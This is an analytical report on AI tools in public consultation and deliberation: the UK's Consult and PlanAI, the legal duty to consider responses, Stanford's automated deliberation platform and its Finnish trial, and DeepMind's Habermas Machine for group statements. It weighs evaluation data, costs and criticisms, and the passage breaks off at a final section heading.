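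The evaluation checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people, an important question for a consultation on their benefits. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers in each group, so the list of themes doesn't seem to have left out disabled people's concerns. The team didn't test for differences by language, age or education.

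To find rare arguments, the Department for Transport's tool lists unusual themes, called "golden insights", alongside the main ones, and officials read a random sample of answers to look for anything missing. Without their help, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified. Someone who knows the subject still has to recognise which unusual points matter.

At the Water Commission, experts read long submissions themselves to deal with technical evidence. This is a sound way to treat a regulator's 40-page letter, but it creates an inequality, because a retired engineer who made an equally good point in the online form may have had it reduced to a label.

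### The duty to consider responses

English courts judge public consultations by four rules called the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case against the London Borough of Brent. A public body must consult while it can still change its mind, give enough information for an intelligent reply, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case against the London Borough of Haringey.

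AI sorting puts the fourth principle at risk. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that a decision-maker who relies on a software summary that omits or distorts what people said has not conscientiously considered the responses. The institute, which sells training and advice on consultations, supports this partly with error rates from AI tools for legal research, a different task, but its legal argument doesn't depend on those rates.

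A reasonable counterargument is that the summary only needs to be accurate enough, and the decision-maker only needs to engage with it. Ministers don't read 50,000 responses themselves, and have long relied on summaries by officials or contractors, who also make mistakes. An AI-assisted summary of every answer could even be safer than a human summary of a sample. However, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns in its transparency record about whether officials can use AI and still read and consider every response appropriately.

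According to the record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. People who object have to approach the department that ran the consultation. This division of responsibility is logical, but a respondent would first have to find out that their answer had the wrong label.

The Consultation Institute advises public bodies to treat AI output as a first draft, check it against the original responses and keep a record of the checks. It recommends separate handling for coordinated AI-written responses, which were also a problem in Britain's vaping consultation. It also warns that deleting 500 identical emails from an ordinary campaign would breach the fourth principle, while counting them as 500 independent pieces of evidence would distort the analysis. It suggests counting every email but summarising the shared text once. The Water Commission came close to this by publishing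 the size of each campaign.

In 2026, campaigners threatened to take the government to court over its consultation on children's online safety. MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use* (2026) reported in April that lawyers for two campaigners argued the process was unlawful because families had to accept a privacy policy that let the government share their data with companies including Meta and Google. The campaigners also objected that AI tools might be biased and that technology companies had a conflict of interest, according to City AM's *Starmer targets social media giants as Kendall faces AI legal threat*. These arguments are mostly about data and independence, so a court could rule on them without deciding whether sorting responses with an LLM counts as conscientious consideration.

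A separate dispute concerned the Equality and Human Rights Commission's code of practice for services, which covers access to single-sex facilities. QueerAF's *EHRC confirms AI used for consultation about segregating Trans+ people* reported that the commission had confirmed "supervised use of AI" alongside expert legal assessment. Good Law Project, a campaign group, had published a message in which, it said, the commission accepted that the approach might miss insightful points made only once or rarely. The group later removed the leaked material under threat of legal action.

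### PlanAI in local councils

Local councils have tried a similar approach with PlanAI, a tool from the University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning service for Cambridge and its surroundings. It summarises comments on local plans, which set where homes and businesses can go. The first trial cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by Britain's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), reports savings of about 90% across five more planning authorities.

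These savings apply to one stage of the work. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and three months to revise its plan, found that PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policy, especially where policies overlapped. Some early reports also didn't distinguish widely raised issues from those few people had raised. MHCLG gives no accuracy score, so it is hard to know how much checking the drafts need.

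Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand. At that rate the option adds little work, and it means people don't have to choose between accepting the data policy and staying silent, as the online safety campaigners complained they had to.

### What happened to the time saved

The government's largest claim is that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs. But the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that the whole process costs £20 million, so saving that much would leave no paid time for editing themes, checking labels or reading difficult answers. The Department for Transport's estimate for its own tool is more believable: a saving of 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

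DSIT's early finding that Consult was 400 times cheaper and 120 times quicker has a similar limitation. It compares three minutes of computing with six hours of human labelling, and labelling is only part of analysing the responses.

One of the Scottish officials said that the tool "saved us a heck of a lot of time", and others said that they could turn sooner to what the answers meant for policy. But even instant sorting would have shortened the public's wait for a reply by at most five weeks out of about 19. The consultation closed on 14 February 2025, and Makinson and colleagues dated their evaluation 20 March. The government's response was due by the end of June, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

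Scotland's eventual response was reasonably responsive, since it included revised proposals and an account of the feedback. But officials had checked every answer themselves, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they checked only a sample.

Three months after its consultation closed, the Water Commission published an 81-page summary with results for each question and separate sections on the campaigns. Respondents can use it to see how common a view was. The government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Even if it did, that doesn't show that the decision was more responsive to what people wrote.

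The online safety consultation shows that a government can reply quickly without addressing a common request. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026 after drawing more than 116,000 responses, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The government replied on 7 August, little more than ten weeks later. Yet Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, found that the reply never mentioned labels on AI-generated content, which young people had requested more consistently than anything else at seven government events. They made the request in person, so the omission can't be blamed on software that sorts written answers.

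Consult has a waiting list, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for its full rollout across departments. Ministers intend to use it on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. To test whether this helps the public, departments could publish a reply to each main theme, saying what they changed or why they refused, and record how many of the saved hours went into writing those replies.

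## Stanford's deliberation platform: automated moderation of small video groups

Participants on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform talk in small video groups, whereas people who answer a British government consultation write to officials and never meet one another. Software does most of the moderating. The platform's developers designed it for Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s.

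The organisers of a Deliberative Poll survey a sample of the population that is as random as possible. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question a panel of experts and answer the survey again. They don't have to reach agreement. The second survey records their considered opinions, which Fishkin takes as a guide to the public's.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that Fishkin's centre at Stanford organised more than 50 of these events in person between 1990 and 2017. Each needed a venue, trained moderators and travel for a sample of typically 200 to 300 people. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong all worked on the platform and hoped to avoid most of that expense.

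### A session on the platform

Suppose a city is consulting residents on whether drivers should pay to enter its centre. A resident logs in from home, and the software places them in a virtual room with about ten others (the designers aim for 8 to 15). After a short guide to the controls, everyone introduces themselves. A recorded voice then presents the first topic, and the screen shows arguments for and against it that the organisers have vetted.

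All microphones are off at first. The resident clicks "Request to Speak" and gets 45 seconds or, if somebody else is talking, joins a queue that everyone can see. Another button lets the resident cut in for 15 seconds about something urgent, such as a sound problem, while the speaker's timer pauses.

If a resident says nothing for about three minutes, the platform sends them a private message inviting them to speak. A human moderator would have to invite them in front of the whole group. If the entire room is silent for 20 seconds, the platform sends everyone a message.

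Any participant can propose moving to the next topic, which starts an anonymous vote. The group moves on if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. Otherwise the software closes the topic once it has run 20% over its allotted time. The software also recalculates the schedule as the group proceeds. If the organisers plan 10, 10 and 20 minutes for three topics and the first takes 12, the software divides the remaining 28 minutes between the other two in their original proportions, about 9 and 19 minutes.

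In the last 15 minutes, the group prepares questions for the experts. Each person can submit one, the others suggest improvements, and everyone ranks the results. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which in its usual form gives a question no points for each last-place ranking, one point for each ranking one place higher, and so on. If six of ten people rank three questions A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, B wins with 14 points to A's 12, although most people put A first. The method favours questions that nearly everyone finds worth asking. The group then votes again to choose a second question.

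### Which parts use AI

Most of these functions are fixed rules that would work without any AI.

| Function | How it works | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order and time limits | Rule | Nobody, unless staff intervene |
| Deciding when to nudge a quiet person | Rule | The participant, who can ignore it |
| Choosing a neglected argument for a nudge | AI | Organisers, who vetted the arguments |
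| Moving to the next topic | Vote, with a time limit | The group, within that limit |
| Spotting abusive language | AI score and a list of words | A human supervisor |
| Picking each group's questions | Borda count | The group |
| Merging similar questions from many groups | AI | The organisers |

Speech-recognition software transcribes the discussion live, and other AI tools use the transcript to estimate which of the listed arguments the group has covered. If nobody has mentioned that a traffic charge would burden night-shift workers, the platform can nudge a quiet participant by showing them that argument and asking for their opinion. The software can only show arguments from the list, though it might do so at an awkward moment.

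The developers added these argument nudges in May 2022. A month earlier, they had begun skipping some nudges at random, which lets them compare how people behave with and without one.

From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped all nudges from appearing, although the logs recorded them as shown. At least 12 of the platform's large deliberations took place during that period, with more than 6,000 people assigned to them. A researcher who relied on the logs could have credited the nudges with effects they can't have had.

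### Keeping the moderator out of the discussion

Stanford's guidelines bar human moderators from giving opinions, correcting false statements or pushing for consensus. The designers applied the same rules to the software. They gave it no name or character because they wanted participants to address one another and take charge of the discussion instead of deferring to a moderator.

The automated moderator doesn't summarise the discussion either. Summarising means choosing which points matter, and a group could easily adopt the moderator's wording as its own conclusion. By contrast, some other AI systems draft common positions for a group.

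The platform doesn't check facts, so if someone wrongly says that a charge doubled traffic in another city, and nobody else in the group knows better, the claim goes uncorrected unless the briefing material or an expert contradicts it. A live fact-checker would also make mistakes, though, and a correction from the moderator might look like taking sides.

Some participants imagine a person behind the automated moderator, which Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) described as a chatbot with a "calm, friendly voice". In Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, a nurse who took part in one discussion recalled assuming that the voice belonged to Alice Siu, a colleague of Fishkin's who helped manage the event.

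Human supervisors make the decisions that could silence someone. When the software detects possible abuse, it asks uninvolved participants for their view and passes the result to a supervisor, who can send the speaker a message, mute them for a while or remove them. Supervisors can also enter a room without participants seeing them. This helps with technical problems, but organisers should tell participants about it beforehand.

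Although the moderation is automated, most events still have a few administrators, several helpers and somebody on a helpdesk. These people can look after many rooms at once.

### Three large deliberations

By December 2025, more than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on the platform. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants each, some of them school or university exercises.

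These figures include everyone assigned to a room, and may count someone twice if they logged in under two usernames. Published studies usually include only people who completed the surveys before and after the discussion. Meta's forum of December 2022 had 7,863 people assigned, while *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses 6,342, or 81% of them. The gap is much smaller for Meta's 2023 forum, with 1,602 people assigned and 1,529 analysed.

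The platform's records also show how long people stayed. The table gives the hours participants spent in the rooms per person assigned.

| Deliberation | People assigned | Hours scheduled | Average hours attended | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, March 2021 | 564 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 64% |
| Meta, December 2022 | 7,863 | 5 | 2.4 | 48% |
| Finland, November 2023 | 266 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 61% |
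| Taiwan, March 2024 | 468 | 2 | 1.2 | 62% |
| Nepal, May 2025 | 268 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 78% |

These averages include people who left early or missed whole sessions, and groups that finished early also lower them. But even if the 6,342 people in the Meta analysis accounted for every hour attended, they would have averaged only three hours out of five. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that attendance can be volatile online, where people can accept an invitation with little commitment.

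Chile's deliberation on its constitution was well timed, taking place two months before Chileans elected a convention to draft a new one. Stanford's centre wrote up the results. Voters rejected the convention's draft in 2022 and a second draft in 2023, so even a proposal that persuaded the drafters would not have become part of the constitution.

Meta's forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the company's term for shared virtual spaces, covered 32 countries and 19 languages. Meta followed it with forums on generative AI in 2023 and AI agents in 2024. According to Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy, the questions put to participants in 2023 included whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships.

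Meta repeated the forum, which suggests that the company found it useful but doesn't show that participants' conclusions led it to change a product rule. The Gunning principles are for British public bodies, so they don't apply to Meta.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used the platform to ask participants how AI could improve the integrity of online information. Unlike vTaiwan's online voters, these participants spoke to one another. The ministry published a report on the assembly, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with the ministry's later rules.

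### The Finnish trial

The developers first compared the platform with in-person discussion using a 2020 deliberation about solar power in Tokyo. Participants were about as satisfied as those at an earlier in-person event on a similar topic. But the events involved different people at different times, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of the software.

A much better test took place in Finland in November 2023, when researchers from Åbo Akademi and Tampere University organised a Citizens' Parliament with the Finnish parliament, Stanford and the innovation fund Sitra. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers invited 30,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part, each for one weekend. Every participant received €200.

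The researchers randomly assigned 237 people to the Stanford platform, 234 to video meetings with a human moderator, and 200 to in-person meetings in Helsinki with a human moderator. The same moderators worked online and in person. All participants received the same briefing material and could question experts.

They discussed four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that reach parliament if they collect 50,000 signatures. Participants rated their support from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, breaks down the results by setting:

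| | Platform | Video with moderator | In person with moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 to 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 to 6.7 (+1.0) |
| Legal cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 to 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 to 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Keeping fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 to 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 to 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 to 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 to 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 to 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 to 4.2 (−1.8) |
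| Correct answers to factual questions | 31% to 51% | 32% to 58% | 30% to 54% |

Grönlund and Herne conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the setting slightly affected how much opinions changed but did not affect the outcome overall. This fits the two drug questions, where opinions moved slightly more on the platform than in the moderated video groups, but it fits the fuel questions less well. Support for keeping fuel prices down fell by 0.4 points on the platform and by 1.8 in person.

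Jäske's figures come from a presentation given before the statistical analysis was complete, so they don't show how much of this gap could be due to chance. Jäske notes that participants found fuel taxation technical and difficult to discuss. A moderator might matter more on a subject like that, but this is a guess based on only four questions.

Participants' ratings were high in all three settings but differed more clearly. On the platform, 83% were very or fairly satisfied with the Citizens' Parliament, compared with 93% in the moderated video groups and 95% in person. Platform users were also less likely to feel that others had heard them, that they could say what they really thought, or that people gave reasons for their opinions.

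The middle group, which met on Zoom with human moderators, helps to explain these results. Moving from a hotel to a video call lowered satisfaction by two percentage points, and replacing the human moderator with the platform lowered it by another ten. The second step also changed the video software and introduced the queue and timers. Even so, the drop in satisfaction seems to have more to do with how the discussion was run than with being online.

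A British trial supports this interpretation. In 2025, the innovation foundation Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, randomly assigning 280 people to meet online or in person with the same team of facilitators. The trial found no evidence that meeting in person was better, but with only about 140 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small difference.

### What similar opinion shifts can establish

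According to *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues, the Finnish researchers predicted before the analysis that opinion changes would not differ between the settings. This kind of prediction is hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no statistically significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

A stronger test would be to choose a margin in advance, such as half a point on the ten-point scale, and then check whether the data rule out a larger difference. The platform and the moderated video groups differed by a full point on fuel prices, so they would be unlikely to pass on that question.

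Similar shifts in opinion also don't show that the discussions caused them. Everyone in the Finnish trial received a briefing pack and heard experts, and either could have changed people's minds. The trial had no group that read the material without discussing it. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes an American trial in 2012 that did include such a group. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, opinions also shifted in a comparison group that didn't use the chatbot.

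Gelauff and colleagues mention another solution, which researchers used in a Norwegian deliberation on the platform. Two groups discussed different topics, so each could serve as the other's comparison group. Both groups had agreed to join a video discussion, so differences between people who agree to this and people who only answer surveys would not bias the comparison.

An average also doesn't show whether opinions became more polarised. If half of a group becomes two points more favourable and the other half two points less, the average stays the same, but the group becomes more divided or more united, depending on where its members started. Grönlund and Herne report that opinions became less polarised in all three Finnish settings.

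Support for cheap fuel fell most in person, but that doesn't mean the in-person discussions were better, because there is no correct level of support. On the knowledge test, which has correct answers, the platform's users improved slightly less than the other groups. They got about 1.6 more of the eight questions right after the weekend, compared with 2.1 more in the moderated video groups and 1.9 more in person.

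Dropout also matters because people who leave may differ from those who stay. The platform recorded 266 people as assigned in Finland, while the researchers analysed 237. The difference of 29 could include people who left early, skipped a survey or logged in twice. Jäske reports that few dropped out overall.

### Who represented Finland

The participants matched the population well by sex, language and region, but were younger. People aged 18 to 34 made up 39% of participants and 24% of the population, while those aged 65 to 80 made up 17% of participants and 29% of the population.

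This affected the results, because the oldest participants became 1.8 points more favourable to drug-use rooms and the youngest only 0.4. Weighting each age group by its share of the population would raise the average shift from 0.7 to about 0.9.

The Finnish parliament helped pay for the event, and the researchers promised to send its committees a statement on each subject. The finance committee heard from Grönlund and Herne on fuel taxes in February 2024. When the final report came out that April, parliament had not yet held a hearing on the drug proposals. After a hearing, lawmakers still have to say what they think of the participants' conclusions.

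Cost is the best argument for the platform in Finland. Herne says in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that automated moderation is considerably cheaper. The organisers still had to pay participants, prepare the briefing and find experts, but they didn't need a hotel or a moderator for every ten people. A parliament might reasonably accept somewhat lower satisfaction to hear from several times as many citizens.

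### The Nepalese trial

In May 2025, researchers led by the University of Lausanne tested the platform in Nepal, where technical conditions were harder. Participants discussed agricultural policy in Nepali for an hour and a half, using only audio. Gelauff and colleagues report that 268 people were assigned to the platform and that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal.

The trial took place during the year when the AI nudges weren't appearing. Participants had the queue, the timers and the structured agenda, but received no private encouragement to speak and no prompts about neglected arguments. If the discussions went about as well as those held offline, that was due to the simple rules. The result can't show whether the nudges help.

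The Nepalese deliberation had the highest attendance rate of the five in the table, at 78%. It was a single 90-minute session, which is much easier to finish than a weekend of discussions, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the platform kept participants more engaged.

### Speaking time

The 45-second limit on each turn prevents long speeches, but it doesn't make speaking time equal. A 40-minute discussion has room for about 53 full turns, or a little under five each in a group of 11. Someone who rejoins the queue after every turn could still speak ten times while another person never joins it.

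In early tests, a weighted queue gave slightly more equal results, but the developers rejected it because participants preferred a queue they could understand. This choice favours accountability over equality. It also makes the nudges more important, since nothing else on the platform encourages a particular person to speak.

Because the software logs every turn, researchers can link speaking time to survey answers about sex and education. The fairest measure compares a group's share of the talking with its share of the people present. If women made up 50% of a room but spoke for 16 of its 40 minutes, their share of the talking would be 40%. Gelauff and colleagues cite 2025 work by Young Jee Kim that matched transcripts with surveys in this way to study how participants' backgrounds relate to their participation.

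Finnish participants gave an average score of 9.3 out of 10 to the statement that they had enough turns to speak, and 3.5 to the statement that some people dominated. Yet they rated the automated moderator, which gives everyone the same time limit, as the least even-handed. One explanation is that people judge fairness partly by whether they see someone step in. Jäske reports that the human moderators were busy encouraging quiet participants and restraining louder ones. The software's nudges to include people are private, so the rest of the group can't see them.

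Comparisons of how equally people speak online and in person can easily mislead. In the 2012 American trial, one online format had four 75-minute sessions lightly facilitated by students, while an in-person format lasted two and a half days with three active facilitators per group. If people spoke more equally in one format, the facilitators or the extra time could explain the difference.

### Recruitment by lot or the software?

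Participants mostly describe these deliberations as respectful and useful. The software is one possible reason, but organisers also recruited a mixed group, paid its members, gave them balanced information and arranged for experts to answer their questions.

The Finnish trial kept all of that the same and changed only the setting and moderation. Discussions went well in all three settings, and best where people moderated them. The software was therefore good enough to replace a moderator, but it can't be the main reason the discussions went well.

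Recruitment probably matters more than the software, since a group drawn from the whole country is likely to include people who disagree. But a lottery only determines who is invited, and in Finland fewer than 8% of those invited volunteered. Their most important reason for taking part, rated 4.4 out of 5, was to help develop Finnish democracy. People with that motive may be unusually willing to listen, whatever software they use.

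A random draw doesn't guarantee variety in each room either. The reporter from Democracy Journal followed a group of about 12 people that was mostly old and white, despite careful sampling for the whole event. The software can point out arguments that such a group hasn't raised, but it can't supply the experience of people who aren't there.

Organisers could separate the two explanations by running the same agenda on the platform with two sets of people, one recruited by lot and one by open invitation. The distinction matters for Fishkin's hope of extending deliberation to whole populations, because most of the evidence for good discussion comes from people who received a personal invitation and, in Finland, €200 for the weekend.

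## The Habermas Machine: AI-written statements of common ground

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write a text that the members of a group should all be able to accept, whereas Stanford's automated moderator doesn't summarise what a group has said. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine with people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose ideas also underlie the Discourse Quality Index.

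The system is modeled on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes something they might all accept. Participants never speak or write to one another.

### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members. They get a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" and five minutes to write down what they think. Opinions average 65 words and usually include a reason.

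An LLM reads the participants' opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects a winner from the predicted rankings. In the main experiments, the software ran this process several times so that participants had more than one statement to choose from.

The participants then rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The LLM drafts revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the earlier winner, and the selection process repeats. Finally, participants choose between the best first version and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

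The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It gives every draft a score for each person, and converts the scores into preferences with a standard formula:

**probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If statement A scores one point higher than statement B for someone, the model predicts a roughly 73% chance that the person will prefer A. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election, which uses these predictions, contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

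Predicting participants' rankings could also be unfair to some of them. If the model misreads people who write non-standard English, it will rank the drafts wrongly on their behalf, and they can't support a draft that was eliminated before they saw it. The 2026 essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

### How the voting rule chooses

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose the LLM has drafted three statements on the voting age:

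- **A:** Lower it to 16 for all elections.
- **B:** Lower it to 16 for local elections, and review the results after five years.
- **C:** Keep it at 18, and teach more about politics in schools.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | B | A | C |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ewan | C | B | A |

In a plurality vote, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. But Chloe, Dev and Ewan prefer B to A, and Amina, Ben and Chloe prefer B to C. B wins both comparisons by three to two, so the Schulze method chooses it.

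Sometimes statement A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method disregards the narrowest of these wins. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one LLM has written all 16.

However, the rule doesn't protect minorities, because a statement that most people rank first always wins. If Chloe had put A first, A would have won even though Dev and Ewan like it least. Any concession to the minority therefore has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

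Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the Habermas Machine's idea of fairness as utilitarian, arguing that the system adds up everyone's expected agreement. That criticism better fits a 2022 predecessor, because the Habermas Machine's voting rule uses only the order in which people rank the statements. The developers explain in their essay that comparing the strength of people's preferences is questionable and may reward exaggeration.

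### The comparison with human mediators

The study's total of 5,734 participants covers several experiments and the sessions used to train the models. Only 439 people, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators.

Each group had six places, and the researchers chose one member at random to be the mediator. For each question, the others compared the mediator's statement with one by the Habermas Machine. There was no critique stage. All participants earned more than the living wage, and mediators could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay by writing statements the group preferred.

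Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statement had 36% greater odds of a higher rating for agreement and 54% greater odds of a higher rating for quality. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. The AI's advantage on agreement remained after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

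Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals. A professional would normally ask people questions before drafting, and could return with a second proposal. The experiment therefore shows that the system wrote somewhat better statements than motivated amateurs working under the same restrictions. The developers emphasized speed more, since the AI took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

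The AI's better writing may not explain why people changed their minds. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplement, reports that human mediators increased agreement within groups by about as much as the AI did. Tessler and colleagues also found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediators won, and suggest that private mediation itself may be responsible.

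### Agreement within groups

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who discussed three questions each. Participants rated their position on every question before and after the session. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100.

Agreement rose by about 9, 9 and 6 points in three sets of groups. One person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

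To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to change agreement, the researchers had 372 more participants read and rate what the rest of their group had written. Agreement in these groups did not change. This is good evidence that the group statements added something, but the test didn't compare them with ordinary discussion, because these participants couldn't reply to each other either. They also skipped the critique stage, so they spent no time improving a shared text.

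More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and five people who share a mistaken belief could easily endorse a statement that repeats it.

### The weight of minority critiques

In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64% to 68% of the time. The researchers tested whether people favoured it just because they had worked on it, using another 245 participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system generated some of the new statements without the critiques as input. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques did help.

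To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used embeddings, the numerical representations of text that Japan's text maps also use. They placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and calculated how much weight each side had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

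On a line from the majority's position at 0 to the minority's at 1, the average statement moved from 0.29 to 0.36, a real but small concession to the minority. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. It also can't establish whether a particular objection survived.

People's opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A dissenter could therefore see their criticism reflected in the AI-written statement and still end up in a smaller minority.

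### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a final experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

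| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

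The event was only loosely a citizens' assembly, because participants heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase, both of which are normal in an assembly. There was also no comparable group that considered the questions without the AI, so any changes of mind might have come just from spending 15 minutes thinking about a topic such as prisons.

The researchers also checked whether the AI had pushed people in one direction. Groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move towards that position, but with 200 participants, the test could have missed a modest influence.

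### Deliberation without conversation

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to calling this process deliberation. Sætra argues that people who deal only with a machine miss the friction through which they come to understand one another's values. The study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. Palomo Hernández adds that participants write opinions and rate texts but never defend a position to their peers.

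The developers, Tessler and colleagues, accept part of this in their 2026 essay on the system and Fishkin's trilemma. They acknowledge that private mediation may do little for trust and empathy, but argue that it also frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, most participants felt that they had influenced the outcome, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether a good proposal requires personal contact.

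Participants give reasons, see other views in the group statement and sometimes change their minds. But a participant who thinks someone else's argument is wrong can only criticise the draft, and the other person never has to answer. The essay also describes a use that avoids this problem, in which a human facilitator edits the AI's draft and brings it to a group that is already talking.

Critics also dispute the system's aim. Palomo Hernández argues that Habermas expected speakers to be open to agreement, but did not think a discussion had to end in it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Volpe. The developers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for instance that the group agrees on X but not on Y. However, the voting rule always produces a winner, even if everybody dislikes all the options, so an organiser would need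 to publish how strongly people endorsed the winning text as well as the text itself.

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question the ratings. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the statements because they thought the AI was objective, without understanding the choices behind its design. Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement attributed to either a human or an AI.

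### Agreement through vague wording

People can also agree on a text because it commits them to very little. Cyclists and drivers could both endorse "The council should balance the needs of all road users" and still disagree about a proposal to remove 40 parking spaces. A system that selects the most widely acceptable text may therefore favor vague statements like this.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that bland or abstract statements attract agreement across groups more easily than specific ones. A search for common ground may therefore produce nothing concrete enough for a peace agreement. The study proposes scoring statements for concreteness as well as agreement.

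There is some evidence that the Habermas Machine avoids the worst of this, since outside raters found its statements more informative than those written by human mediators. But a statement can be informative about a group's opinions without including a recommendation for what anyone should do.

In 60% of cases, participants said that their view had not changed, yet in two-thirds of cases they chose the group's final statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. At least a quarter of the responses must therefore have come from people who reported no change of view but preferred the group's text. The text may have expressed their opinion better than they had, or been broad enough to fit several opinions.

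For example, in a discussion of compulsory voting described in the LessWrong explainer, the group leaned against fining people who don't vote. The AI's statement added that the government should invest in other ways to raise turnout, which no participant had mentioned. This is a sensible compromise but, like some of the popular proposals in Bowling Green, it leaves out the cost.

A better test would be to ask participants, after the vote, to choose between two or three specific policies, each compatible with the agreed text. If the group split along its original lines, the wording would have hidden the disagreement.

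### From five people to a public decision

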